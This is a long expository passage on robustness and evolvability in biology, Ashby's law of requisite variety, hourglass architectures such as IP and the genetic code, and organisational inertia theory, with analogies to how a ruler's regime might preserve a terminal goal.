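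Chandra and colleagues tried to expose the weakness in yeast. They grew cells in ethanol, which lowers the amount of the later enzymes, starved them briefly and then gave them glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling, as the theory suggests, while cells grown in glucose did not. No individual cell kept oscillating under any of the conditions they tried. Other researchers have seen lasting oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions. Healthy yeast seems to stay well away from the limit.

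### From models to regimes

Bode's theorem does not apply to a government, because officials change the rules as they go, respond to many things at once, and may react more strongly to a small protest than to a big one. The thermostat is still a useful analogy. If a ministry learns of food shortages six months late and reacts with huge purchases, it may create a glut followed by another shortage. Historical and economic evidence is needed to determine whether a particular ministry does this.

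No theorem shows that fragility is always conserved in societies, with every new protection creating an equal weakness somewhere else. The risk of famine and the risk of a coup also have no common unit in which to add them. Alderson and Doyle argue that calling a whole system robust or fragile, without naming a function and a disturbance, can only mean that it handles its tradeoffs well or badly. They also say their framework leaves out human and policy issues, which can matter more than the technology.

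Even in engineering and biology, researchers disagree about how closely robustness and fragility are linked. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents them as "inevitably intertwined". *Degeneracy*, a paper on biological systems, makes the weaker claim that new components sometimes create new vulnerabilities, but can still be worth having if they prevent more harm than they cause. The weaker claim fits the models better. In the budget model, doubling the number of soldiers halves the loss from every threat. A ruler with twice as many soldiers has an expected loss of 1.87 even when they are in the wrong places, slightly less than a poorer ruler who splits soldiers equally. Wealth can therefore make up for a good deal of rigidity, at least against threats that the regime has some defence against.

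Of these models, the budget model is the closest to a ruler's problem, and in it a regime does better if it can notice change and move its resources. A regime that watches only for the last kind of plot is keeping its surveillance resources fixed. Engineers often keep a system flexible with an hourglass architecture, in which a thin fixed layer lets everything above and below it vary.

But the soldiers in the model have no aims of their own. A real army that can move quickly from the border to the capital to put down a revolt can also start one. In 49 BC, for example, Julius Caesar marched on Rome with troops he had commanded in Gaul.

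## Does robustness stop living things from evolving?

Life has persisted for more than three billion years while environments changed and genes mutated. Biologists call an organism robust to mutation if mutations usually leave its form and functions intact. Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that natural selection can favor.

Real organisms are fairly robust to mutation and still evolve, although robustness and the ability to evolve seem to conflict. Natural selection can favour one individual over another only if they differ, so it cannot act on mutations that change nothing. A species perfectly protected against mutation could not adapt its body when the climate changed.

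### Robust structures and robust sequences

Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, studied the conflict in RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit. The order of the units, called the sequence, determines the structure into which the chain folds. Wagner used a computer to predict the structures of chains 30 units long. About 10¹⁸ such sequences are possible, but there are far fewer structures, so many sequences fold into the same one. Even a structure formed by only one in a million random sequences has about 10¹² sequences, and common structures have many more. In chains made from only two of the four units, about 10% of the structures account for over 93% of the sequences, according to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*.

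A mutation can change any of the 30 units to one of three others, so each sequence has 90 neighbours. Some of these neighbours fold into the same structure as the original. A series of mutations that preserve the structure can lead far from the original sequence, and biologists call the set of sequences connected in this way a neutral network.

For a single sequence, robustness does conflict with the capacity to evolve. If 60 of a sequence's 90 neighbours keep its structure, at most 30 new structures are one mutation away, compared with 70 if only 20 neighbours keep it. Across 75,000 sequences, Wagner found a correlation of −0.64 between robustness and the number of new structures within reach.

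For a whole structure, the relationship is reversed. Wagner averaged robustness over the sequences that share a structure and estimated how many new structures lie one mutation away from any of them. Across 25,000 structures, the correlation was +0.55. Robust structures tend to have much larger networks of sequences, and different parts of a network border on different structures. When Wagner pooled the neighbours of 100 sequences from the same network, the number of different new structures was typically 60% of what it would have been with no overlap.

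Wagner could not count every sequence in such vast networks, so he multiplied the count from each sample by the frequency of the structure. This builds part of the result into the measure. His simulated populations are better evidence. He compared a common, robust structure with a rare, fragile one, starting each population with 500 identical sequences. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and the program replaced any that lost the structure with copies of those that kept it. After ten generations, the populations with the robust structure had an average of 2,118 different new structures one mutation away, compared with 874 for those with the fragile one. The robust populations lost fewer sequences to mutation, so they spread over more of their network.

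The advantage does not extend to distant targets. When Wagner let sequences mutate until they reached a randomly chosen structure, the robustness of the starting sequence barely affected how long the search took. Half of the searches passed through 63 or more structures on the way, which left the starting point with little influence.

### When robustness speeds adaptation

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) worked out how robustness affects the speed of adaptation. In their model, a fraction q of mutations have no effect on an individual's form, so q measures robustness. Any other mutation produces one of the K forms within the individual's reach, out of P possible forms. At first all of these forms are lethal. Then the environment changes, one of them becomes the best, and the population has to wait for a mutation that produces it.

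If every genetic type can reach every form through a single mutation (K = P), robustness always slows adaptation, because some mutations that might have produced the right form have no effect instead. If K is smaller than P, a mutation with no visible effect can still put a different set of forms within reach. For example, if P is 100 and K is 5, one genetic type has a 5% chance of being a single mutation away from the form it needs. Among 20 independent types, the chance that at least one is that close is 64%.

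A robust population accumulates more of these types, but its members are less likely to take the final step. With K = 5, the chance that the next mutation in a well-placed individual produces the needed form is (1 − q)/5, which is 10% when q is 0.5 and 2% when q is 0.9. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. That level is higher when each individual can reach a smaller share of the possible forms. Robustness is more likely to slow adaptation in populations that are large or have high mutation rates.

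To see which case applies to a real molecule, Draghi and colleagues estimated K and P for RNA chains of 40 units. K was about 19 and P more than 60,000, which is well within the range where some robustness helps. Rigato and Fusco (2020) argue that most organisms could not consistently adapt without a minimum level of robustness. Changing conditions may also produce robustness as a by-product. In simulations from *The variability of evolvability*, gene networks that evolved in variable environments became more robust to mutation than those that evolved in constant ones, although the model never rewarded robustness directly.

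### Experiments with proteins and bacteria

Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect until the environment or another gene changes. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, found that it can speed up adaptation in a real molecule. The Santa Fe Institute's *Hidden genetic variations power evolutionary leaps*, an article about a 2019 protein experiment, compares such variation to a savings account for emergencies. The researchers let yellow fluorescent proteins accumulate variation, then selected for green fluorescence. The populations with cryptic variation ended up fitter and more diverse than those without it.

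However, more diverse populations do not always evolve faster. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) put bacteria carrying a yellow fluorescent protein through four rounds of mutation. Under strong selection, only the brightest 20% or so survived each round. Under weak selection, about 65% survived, and in a third group all did. The researchers then selected every population for green fluorescence over four more rounds. The strongly selected populations turned green faster than the weakly selected ones, despite being less diverse.

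Strong selection had favoured proteins that folded well, and these were also more robust. After further random mutation, a strongly selected population had 3.8 times as many variants greener than the original protein as a weakly selected one did. Only two mutations shift the colour to green, and other mutations are about 400 times as common. A protein that acquires one of the two will therefore usually acquire harmful mutations as well, and it has to keep working despite them. Much of the diversity in the weakly selected populations consisted of harmful mutations, so their proteins could tolerate fewer new ones.

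Selection can also act on evolvability. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made bacteria switch repeatedly between two types, one that forms a mat on the surface of a liquid and one that does not. Each switch required a new mutation. A lineage that failed to produce the required type within three or six days went extinct and was replaced by a successful one. The experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

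In the most successful group, which completed 80 switches, one gene acquired a stretch of seven DNA letters that easily duplicated and shrank back, turning the gene off and on. The gene's mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate across the rest of the genome stayed the same. Extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Two other groups lost genes for DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome at least 300-fold. The fourth group died out at the 48th switch.

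Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were contrived. The same two challenges kept alternating, so the lineages became good at meeting a challenge they had already met dozens of times. There is weaker evidence that they would cope better with an unfamiliar one. Switches between mat-forming and mat-free types carried an additional mutation 21% of the time when they used the repeated stretch, compared with 6% for other switches, and some of these mutations were beneficial. Bacteria that switched early also had more time to improve in other ways.

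Other adaptations prevent later ones. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* reports an experiment on bacteria that had become resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin through single mutations in the same gene. Some of these mutants readily evolved resistance to related drugs, while others could not adapt further under the experiment's conditions.

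### Why protected parts decay

Robustness can also weaken the parts it protects. Frank (2007) gives the example of glasses in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*. If everyone wears glasses, poor eyesight does less harm, so natural eyesight may worsen over many generations even though people see better overall.

Frank's main model concerns a receptor in a cell that must respond to the right molecule and ignore similar ones. The receptor can become better at telling them apart, which burdens the cell, or the cell can wait longer before responding, since wrong molecules fall off sooner. If d is the receptor's power to discriminate and t is the delay, a wrong molecule triggers a response with probability e^−(1+d)t. Raising d from 1 to 2 cuts this probability from 13.5% to 5% when t = 1, but only from 0.25% to 0.01% when t = 3. A longer delay therefore makes a good receptor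 much less valuable, and selection favours one that burdens the cell less. Harmful mutations also accumulate in the receptor because they matter less, but Frank expects this effect to be smaller.

The new protection can become impossible to remove. If an animal evolves an additional defence against cancer, its older defences may decay until it cannot survive without the new one. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, concedes that clear biological cases are hard to find, because researchers would have to trace both the origin of a protection and the later decline of what it protected. His best example comes from computing, where engineers used to store data on expensive, reliable disks. Once they learned to spread copies across several disks, they could buy cheaper ones that failed more often.

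*A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) shows a related kind of decay. The experiment tested the biologist Susumu Ohno's idea that a spare copy of a gene is free to evolve a new function. The researchers gave bacteria either one or two working copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and ran five rounds of mutation and selection. The second copy added robustness. When they selected for green light, the first round of mutations stopped 74% of the single-copy variants from glowing but only 59% of the double-copy ones.

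The populations with two copies were also more diverse, but relative to their starting brightness they did not improve any faster. One copy soon broke in many cells: 38% had a dead copy after one round, and 81% did after four. The researchers caused about two changes per protein each round, far more than occur in nature, so the decay was unusually quick. The decay also came from harmful mutations, which Frank considers the lesser cause, and the experiment does not test his claim about parts that take fewer resources to make.

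### Living fossils

Some lineages seem to have lasted for hundreds of millions of years with little change. Charles Darwin called such species "living fossils" in 1859. The usual examples are horseshoe crabs, coelacanths (large deep-water fish), gars (long-snouted freshwater fish) and the tuatara (a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand). If they have survived with so little change, evolvability may matter less for survival than it appears to in the laboratory.

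The bodies of living fossils have changed slowly, but faster than the name suggests. Horseshoe crabs from about 445 million years ago already had a crescent-shaped head shield and a pointed tail. The living coelacanth, however, is much larger than *Macropoma*, a close relative from the age of the dinosaurs, and their skeletons differ. Didier Casane and Patrick Laurenti argued in 2013 that biologists should stop calling the coelacanth a living fossil.

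The DNA evidence is also mixed. In 1994, John Avise and colleagues found no marked slowdown in the evolution of horseshoe crabs' mitochondrial DNA. In 2013, Chris Amemiya and colleagues sequenced the African coelacanth's genome and found that its protein-coding genes had evolved more slowly than those of land vertebrates, but that other parts of the genome had not. The tuatara's main genome has changed more slowly than that of any lizard or snake yet compared with it. But a 2008 study of ancient bones estimated that its mitochondrial DNA was evolving at one of the fastest rates of any vertebrate. Other researchers disputed that estimate, partly because rates measured over a few thousand years include harmful mutations that selection later removes.

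Gars are the clearest case of slow change. In *The genomic signatures of evolutionary stasis* (2024), Chase Brownstein and colleagues compared 1,105 stretches of protein-coding DNA in 481 vertebrate species and found that gars and sturgeons had the lowest rates of change of all jawed vertebrates. Two kinds of gar whose ancestors separated over 100 million years ago still produce fertile hybrids.

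Darwin's explanation was that these species had lived in confined areas with less competition. That may be true of the coelacanth, which shelters in deep underwater caves, but horseshoe crabs live along coasts where temperature and salinity vary widely. Stabilising selection, which removes individuals that depart from a form that works, explains horseshoe crabs better because it can keep the body stable while much of the DNA changes. It does not explain gars, whose DNA has changed slowly even at positions that don't affect proteins. Brownstein and colleagues suspect that gars are unusually good at repairing their DNA.

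The survival of these lineages may also owe a lot to chance. Rates of change vary, so among thousands of lineages some will change very slowly, and a few of those will happen to survive. The tuatara is the last survivor of a group that once included swimming reptiles and plant-eaters. We notice the slow lineages that survived but have no count of those that died out, so living fossils show that a lineage can change slowly and survive for a long time, but not that slow change makes survival more likely.

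### What a regime could take from this

Selection in these experiments acts on large populations that reproduce and die quickly. A regime is a single organisation, and selection among organisations may work differently. Still, one limited lesson seems to apply, which is that a population often adapts faster if its members already differ in ways that have not mattered yet. A regime might have a similar reserve in officials who do the same work equally well but have different training, contacts and ideas. If the ruler replaces them with people who all think alike, the ministry may run just as smoothly this year, but it will have fewer ideas in a crisis. Incompetent officials would add variety too, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that such variety can do more harm than good.

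Lineages have no goals to preserve. Birds descend from dinosaurs, and biologists count the dinosaur lineage as surviving even though almost everything about the animals' way of life has changed. Some features, such as the genetic code, have stayed nearly the same across all of life, but no organism set out to keep them.

In Wagner's simulations, selection kept the structure fixed while the sequences spread out, which resembles a regime that keeps its goal and varies its methods. But evolvability there meant access to other structures, and a population gives up its current structure when it uses that access. Hidden variation among officials is therefore useful to the ruler if the structure stands for the regime's methods, but it makes value drift easier if the structure stands for the terminal goal.

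## How can a system hold one thing fixed by changing others?

Keeping one thing constant in a changing world usually means changing something else. A driver on a winding road keeps a steady distance from the verge by constantly turning the steering wheel. If the wheel stayed still, the car would leave the road at the first bend. The example comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby saw no contradiction here because the wheel's angle and the car's distance from the verge are different variables. A ruler could likewise hold a terminal goal fixed by changing policies, provided the regime has enough different policies and chooses well among them.

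### The law of requisite variety

Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as its temperature or blood volume. Outside disturbances can push these variables past their limits. A tortoise's shell gives the same protection against many kinds of blow, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. A fencer who succeeds has about as much blood after the duel as if it had never happened.

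Defence of the fencer's kind requires a large enough stock of responses. Suppose a river can rise by any whole number of feet from 1 to 16, and the keeper of a dam can lower the water by 0, 1, 2 or 3 feet. The keeper sees each rise coming and wants as few different water levels as possible. The best plan leaves four:

| Rise in the river (feet) | Keeper lowers it by (feet) | Final level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
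| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 13 |

At any one gate setting, different rises lead to different levels, so each setting can bring only one rise to a given level. Four settings can therefore bring at most four rises to the same level, and any plan for sixteen rises leaves at least four levels. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

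The law assumes that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. If a marsh upstream soaked up some of the water, so that the sixteen rises reached the dam as only eight, the minimum would fall to two levels. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference page, calls this effect buffering, and the tortoise's shell is also a buffer.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which for probabilities pᵢ is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The assumption is now that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

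H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

and so

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

With sixteen equally likely rises, H(D) is 4 bits. A keeper who uses the four settings equally often and always responds to the same rise in the same way has H(R) = 2 and H(R|D) = 0. That leaves at least 2 bits of entropy in the level, equivalent to four equally likely levels. If the keeper chose settings by rolling a die, H(R|D) would equal H(R), and the minimum would return to 4 bits. Similarly, a ruler who changes policy often but without regard to events gains no control from the changes.

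The number of responses a system needs depends on its goal. The keeper would need sixteen settings to hold the river at exactly 1 foot, but the existing four are enough if the town stays dry at any level up to 13 feet. Similarly, a regime with a strict goal needs more responses than one whose goal allows many outcomes.

The law is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table, so no invention can overcome it, but a real government may not fit the table. Ashby suggested that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, but added that this still had to be tested. The estimate leaves out the officials and police who acted for Hitler. Counting them gives a much larger stock of responses, but only as long as they do what he wants. According to the introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968), many later writers who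 cite the law distort it or have only a slight connection to what he wrote.

Ashby took goals as given from outside, and he pointed out that a perfect regulator gives complete control of the outcome to whoever sets its target. A civil service that could hold a country to any target would serve the founder's successor as well as it served the founder, even if the successor wanted something quite different. Having enough responses helps a ruler reach a goal but does not stop the goal from changing.

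### Changing the rules of response

The dam keeper follows a fixed rule that matches each rise to a gate setting. If an earthquake changed the river's course, the rule might make floods worse. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby described a system that can replace its own rule, and he called such a system ultrastable. When an essential variable goes past its limit, the system keeps switching rules until it reaches one that keeps the variable within limits. Di Paolo (2006) describes such a system as handling ordinary disturbances with its current rule and reorganising itself when a different type arrives.

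Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, from four units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sent a current to the other three, so moving one magnet moved the rest. Four switches, each with 25 positions, set the strength and direction of the currents, which gave 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for these settings from a table of random numbers. With some combinations, the magnets returned to the centre after a push. With others, they swung further out, and when a magnet reached about 45 degrees, its switch moved to a new position.

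In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new switch position brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He then joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and changed switch positions until it settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because its new settings depended on the fibre.

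Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot connected this way keeps making a small roll larger until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable one would also make the roll larger at first, but would change its response once the roll became too large.

However, the aircraft has to survive the search. An ultrastable system changes its rule only after a variable has left its limits, and the homeostat chose its next rule at random. If one rule in ten works, the search takes ten attempts on average. A government can try ten ways of collecting a tax but may not survive long enough to try ten responses to an invasion. It therefore needs warning limits well short of disaster and officials who can rule out bad ideas before trying them. The limits that trigger the search must also stay the same, because a ministry that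 redefines famine each time one occurs keeps its old rule instead of looking for a better one.

### A shared core

Biologists and engineers have found that a system can also combine constancy with change by keeping one small part fixed so that the parts around it can vary. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call such fixed parts "constraints that deconstrain". Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, describe this structure as an hourglass, or a bow tie if drawn sideways, because a narrow set of shared rules connects two much more varied layers.

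Their simplest example is clothing. A person who owns ten garments of each of ten types, such as socks, sweaters and coats, can make 10¹⁰, or ten billion, outfits by wearing one garment of each type in its proper place. This rule excludes almost all of the more than 10³⁰ possible heaps of the 100 garments. But it lets the owner replace any coat without redesigning the socks, because every coat goes over every sweater.

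The Internet Protocol (IP) has the same role in computer networks. It specifies how to label a packet of data with the addresses of its sender and destination. Suppose engineers want five applications, such as email and video, to work over four kinds of network, such as copper wire and radio. If they had to fit each application to each network, they would need twenty connections. With IP in the middle, they need only nine, one for each application and one for each network. If someone invents a fifth kind of network, its builders only have to make it carry IP packets for all five applications to run on it. The inventor of a new application does not need to know which networks it will use.

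The genetic code matches each three-letter group in a gene's RNA copy to a protein building block or a stop signal. A cell's protein-making machinery reads every gene by this code, so when a mutation alters a gene, the cell can make the altered protein without new machinery. The machinery can also become faster or more accurate without changes to the genes, as long as it follows the same code. Harvard Magazine's *Better Living through Evolution* (2005) lists the code among the core processes that Kirschner and Gerhart believe have stayed much the same while animals' forms and behaviour have varied enormously.

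In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) argue that most new animal traits since the Cambrian period, which began over 500 million years ago, came from using these old processes in new combinations, amounts, times and places. Some of the processes adjust to their surroundings. For instance, blood vessels grow toward tissue short of oxygen, so a mutation that lengthens a leg does not need a second one to extend its blood supply. Gerhart and Kirschner conclude that such processes make genetic changes less likely to kill the animal and reduce the number of changes needed for a useful new trait.

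How much a core fixes can affect both the systems that can provide it and the applications that can use it. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, treats a core as a list of guarantees to the applications above it and calls one core weaker than another if its guarantees follow from the other's. Weakening a core never reduces the number of possible systems beneath it and may increase it, because any system that can provide the stronger core can also provide the weaker one. However, it may remove some applications and never adds any, since the stronger core already supports everything that works with the weaker one. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that a change in strength sometimes leaves either the possible systems or the applications unchanged.

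IP, for example, does not guarantee that a packet will arrive. If it did, builders of unreliable radio networks would have to add equipment to meet the guarantee. Programs that need every packet can instead detect missing ones and request them again. Beck recommends a core just strong enough to support the applications its users need. The theorem does not determine which applications those are, and people who want different ones will disagree about the core.

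### What a shared core costs

A core is useful because other parts of the system depend on it, but that dependence also makes it hard to replace. *On the Complexity of Engineered Systems and Its Effect on Protocol Deployment* traces both effects to the same narrow waist, which allows variety above and below it but makes new technology hard to introduce in the waist itself.

IPv4, the version of IP that most of the early internet used, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. Engineers designed its replacement, IPv6, in 1998 with 2¹²⁸ addresses. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* reports that the share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 first reached 50% on 28 March 2026, nearly three decades later. In *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region,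 put the worldwide share at 42% on 23 April, weighting each economy by its number of internet users. APNIC regards 42% to 50% as the likely range. A year earlier, its *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025) put the global share at around 40%.

A computer that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so an early adopter has to run both or pay for a translator. It gets the full benefit only when nearly everyone else has switched. Companies that had already invested in IPv4 kept their equipment and let many devices share one address. Newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6.

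APNIC argues that the slow change to IPv6 does not mean it has failed, since the internet is not a "command economy" and each provider decides for itself. A ruler who could order everyone to switch might do better. Concentration seems to help. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that IPv6 now reaches more than half of the website hosts measured, but this depends heavily on a few large companies. Coordination still takes time. According to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*, Brazil reached that share on 28 October 2026 after two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training. The internet kept working throughout, so people can replace a system's core while it runs if they are willing to operate the old and new cores together for a generation.

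Evolution has no planners to manage such a transition. *Protocol waists and the developmental hourglass* (Frank, 2026) uses this to explain why embryos of related species look more alike in the middle of development than at the beginning or end. Frank proposes that embryos in the middle stage must translate one kind of information into another. For example, a cell cannot directly sense its position, but it can respond to the concentration of a chemical that is strongest at one end of the embryo. Changing this signal would require matching changes in the cells that send and receive it, and evolution rarely produces both at once. The signal therefore stays the same, while the ways of producing it and the genes that respond to it can change.

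One piece of evidence is a fruit fly protein that helps set up the signal between back and belly and also works in frog embryos, although the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. Frank's account is still a hypothesis. It predicts that mid-stage development will be most conserved where this translation takes place, whereas a rival theory emphasises genes with the most connections.

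A fault in the core also spreads widely. If a mother fly has no working copy of the gene *bicoid*, whose protein marks the front end of the embryo, her offspring develop without their front structures. Frank expects faults before or after the translation to do more limited damage. Doyle and Csete make the same point with a coat, which is useless if the seam between shoulder and sleeve fails, however good the cloth. Protection against one set of disturbances comes with sensitivity to another, as in the forest that Carlson and Doyle fitted to known sparks.

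Parasites can also use the core. A virus brings its own genes into a cell, and the cell's machinery makes viral proteins from them because the virus and the cell use the same genetic code. Doyle and Csete call this the greatest weakness of universal cores. An organism with a different code would be safe from most existing viruses, but it could not use genes from other organisms.

### A goal as the core of a regime

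If a regime's terminal goal is its fixed core, the goal should constrain little, so that officials can vary nearly everything else. For the ruler who wants everyone to honour a particular religion, if honouring it means that each family must offer wheat at a particular temple, then a wheat disease or the loss of one city threatens the goal itself. If it means only that people should pray, the regime can change its crops, cities and ministries and still succeed. But there is a counterpart to Beck's tradeoff here, because a goal as loose as "serve the faith" is compatible with almost any policy, so a regime could keep it for a thousand years without settling much about the future.

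A core must also continue to fit its environment. Doyle and Csete point out that engineers designed IP and its companion protocol to survive physical attacks on small networks whose users trusted one another. Today the hardware is fairly reliable and the users are the least trustworthy part, which is one reason the internet has so many security problems. Engineers can replace a protocol that no longer suits its users, but a ruler cannot replace a terminal goal without giving up what the regime was meant to preserve. If survival comes to require something the goal forbids, such as killing in war, no change of tactics will remove the conflict.

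People can also exploit a shared goal. An official who wants a larger budget can present the request as a service to the faith, and if every ministry accepts that justification, the official can use it at any of them.

The genetic code and IPv4 have lasted because so much else depends on them, whether or not anyone values them for their own sake. A ruler might try to protect a goal the same way, by making courts, schools and promotions all refer to it. The official wording would then be hard to change, because every institution would have to change with it. This would protect the meaning less, because officials can keep quoting the same words while they come to want something else.

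## Why do reliable organisations resist change?

A ruler can deliberately make a regime hard to change, but many organisations become that way without anyone intending it. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that this resistance is a by-product of the qualities that help organisations survive. Their theory is called structural inertia theory, after an organisation's tendency to change its core features more slowly than its environment changes.

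### The case for inertia

Hannan and Freeman began with the premise that people want organisations to be reliable and accountable. A hospital's patients want reliable treatment, and its funders want it to account for its money and decisions. Gifted improvisers might sometimes do better, but people hesitate to depend on them. Organisations that are unreliable or cannot explain what they do therefore lose support and tend to fail sooner.

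To be reliable and accountable, a hospital has to do much the same thing from day to day, even when different nurses are on duty. It therefore needs routines that persist when staff change. Many attempts to improve these routines fail because staff have trained for them and other departments plan around them. If selection favours reliable and accountable organisations, and both qualities depend on routines that resist change, then it also favours inertia.

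A population of organisations can become more resistant to change without any single organisation becoming more rigid. Suppose that 50 organisations reorganise often and a tenth of them die each year, while another 50 rarely reorganise and a twentieth die each year. After ten years, about 17 of the first group and 30 of the second remain, so most survivors are ones that rarely reorganise. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) derives a general version of this result. In a closed population of organisations, the median level of inertia rises over time, especially when the organisations' internal connections are intricate and hard to see. The theorem assumes that reorganising is dangerous, which researchers have to check against real organisations.

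Inertia in this theory is relative to how fast the environment changes. An army that takes ten years to reorganise is flexible if weapons change every fifty years and inert if they change every five.

Hannan and Freeman also distinguished an organisation's core from its periphery. They ranked four core features: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy. For a newspaper, these might be serving a political party, letting the owner choose the editor, printing on paper and selling to farmers. Opening another branch office would be a peripheral change. They predicted that core changes would be rarer and more dangerous than peripheral changes, which may even help an organisation survive.

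### Why changing the core is dangerous

New organisations often fail because their members are still learning their jobs and outsiders have little reason to trust them. Hannan and Freeman argued that a core change puts an old organisation back in this position. The organisation loses the benefit of its old routines before the new ones work, even if the new ones would eventually be better.

One change can also force many others. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll treat an organisation's structure as a set of rules, such as who does which work and who commands whom. When one unit changes its rules, the usual practices of the units under it may break the new rules. Each of those units then looks for a local fix, which may cause problems for other units. Their example is General Motors, which adopted a plan for a decentralised structure in 1920. Alfred Sloan, a General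 Motors executive, later recalled that nobody could deduce from the plan which decisions the divisions would make. The company then had to change its product policy, finances and coordination methods to fit the new structure.

Hannan and colleagues add up the time that all the units spend reorganising, even when they reorganise at the same time. If a new budget law forces five ministries to reorganise for six months each, the total is 30 months. A unit is more likely to miss opportunities while it reorganises, so an organisation with a longer total loses more resources and has a higher risk of death. This risk grows with the number and complexity of the connections among units and with the time each unit takes to respond.

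This account redefines a core feature as any feature that sets off a long cascade when it is changed. To Hannan, restricting the theory to the four original features "now seems unfounded". The old list had also let researchers disagree about what they were testing. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, point out that one study treated replacing a chief executive as a peripheral change, while another treated replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as a core change.

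### Newspapers, car makers and savings banks

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett published one of the best-known tests of organisational inertia in 1993, using records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change, and the extra risk then declined over time. The effect also depended on the newspaper's age when it changed. A newspaper that had just made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, though this tendency also faded. An organisation can therefore develop a habit of changing, so inertia does not always mean staying the same.

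Dobrev and colleagues studied American car makers from 1885 to 1981. They counted a firm as changing its core when it moved the centre of its technological niche, meaning the firm's market position in the range of technologies that car makers used. Their results support the prediction that going through such a change raises a firm's risk of failure.

Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loan associations, however, found that change could improve their performance and survival if it responded to a dramatic shift in the environment and built on their existing skills. Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed the field in 1995 and found the evidence patchy and sometimes contradictory. They suggested separating the effect of going through a change from the effect of ending up in a different position, since the process can be harmful even when the new position is helpful.

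Suppose a firm has a 5% risk of failure each year. It could reduce that risk to 3%, but the change would take two years, with a 10% risk of failure in each. Changing would slightly lower the firm's chance of surviving seven years but raise its chance of surviving eight. Its chance of surviving fifty years would be about 19% if it changed and 8% if it didn't. A researcher who followed such firms for five years would therefore conclude that change makes them more likely to fail, while one who followed them for fifty would conclude the opposite. A ruler who wants a regime to last forever should give more weight to the fifty-year result, provided the regime can survive the transition.

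In 2003, Dobrev and colleagues reported that most studies linked core change to a higher risk of organisational death, but warned that researchers often neglect what prompted the change. For example, a failing newspaper may replace its editor because it is losing readers. If it later closes, the replacement would look more dangerous than it was. The evidence that risk rises temporarily after a change is fairly good, but the evidence on how much of that rise the change itself causes is weaker.

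### March's model of learning

Reliable routines can also contain mistakes. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploitation, the use and refinement of what already works, from exploration, the search for something better. Exploitation usually brings quicker and more certain returns, so an organisation that learns from experience tends to shift its effort there. It can become so good at an inferior method that a better one it has never practised looks worse.

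March, an organisation theorist, built a simple model to study one form of this problem. In the model, reality consists of 30 features, each either 1 or −1. The organisation has fifty members, who don't observe reality directly. Each member starts with a random belief about every feature (1, −1 or no opinion). The organisation also has a code, a set of official beliefs that starts blank.

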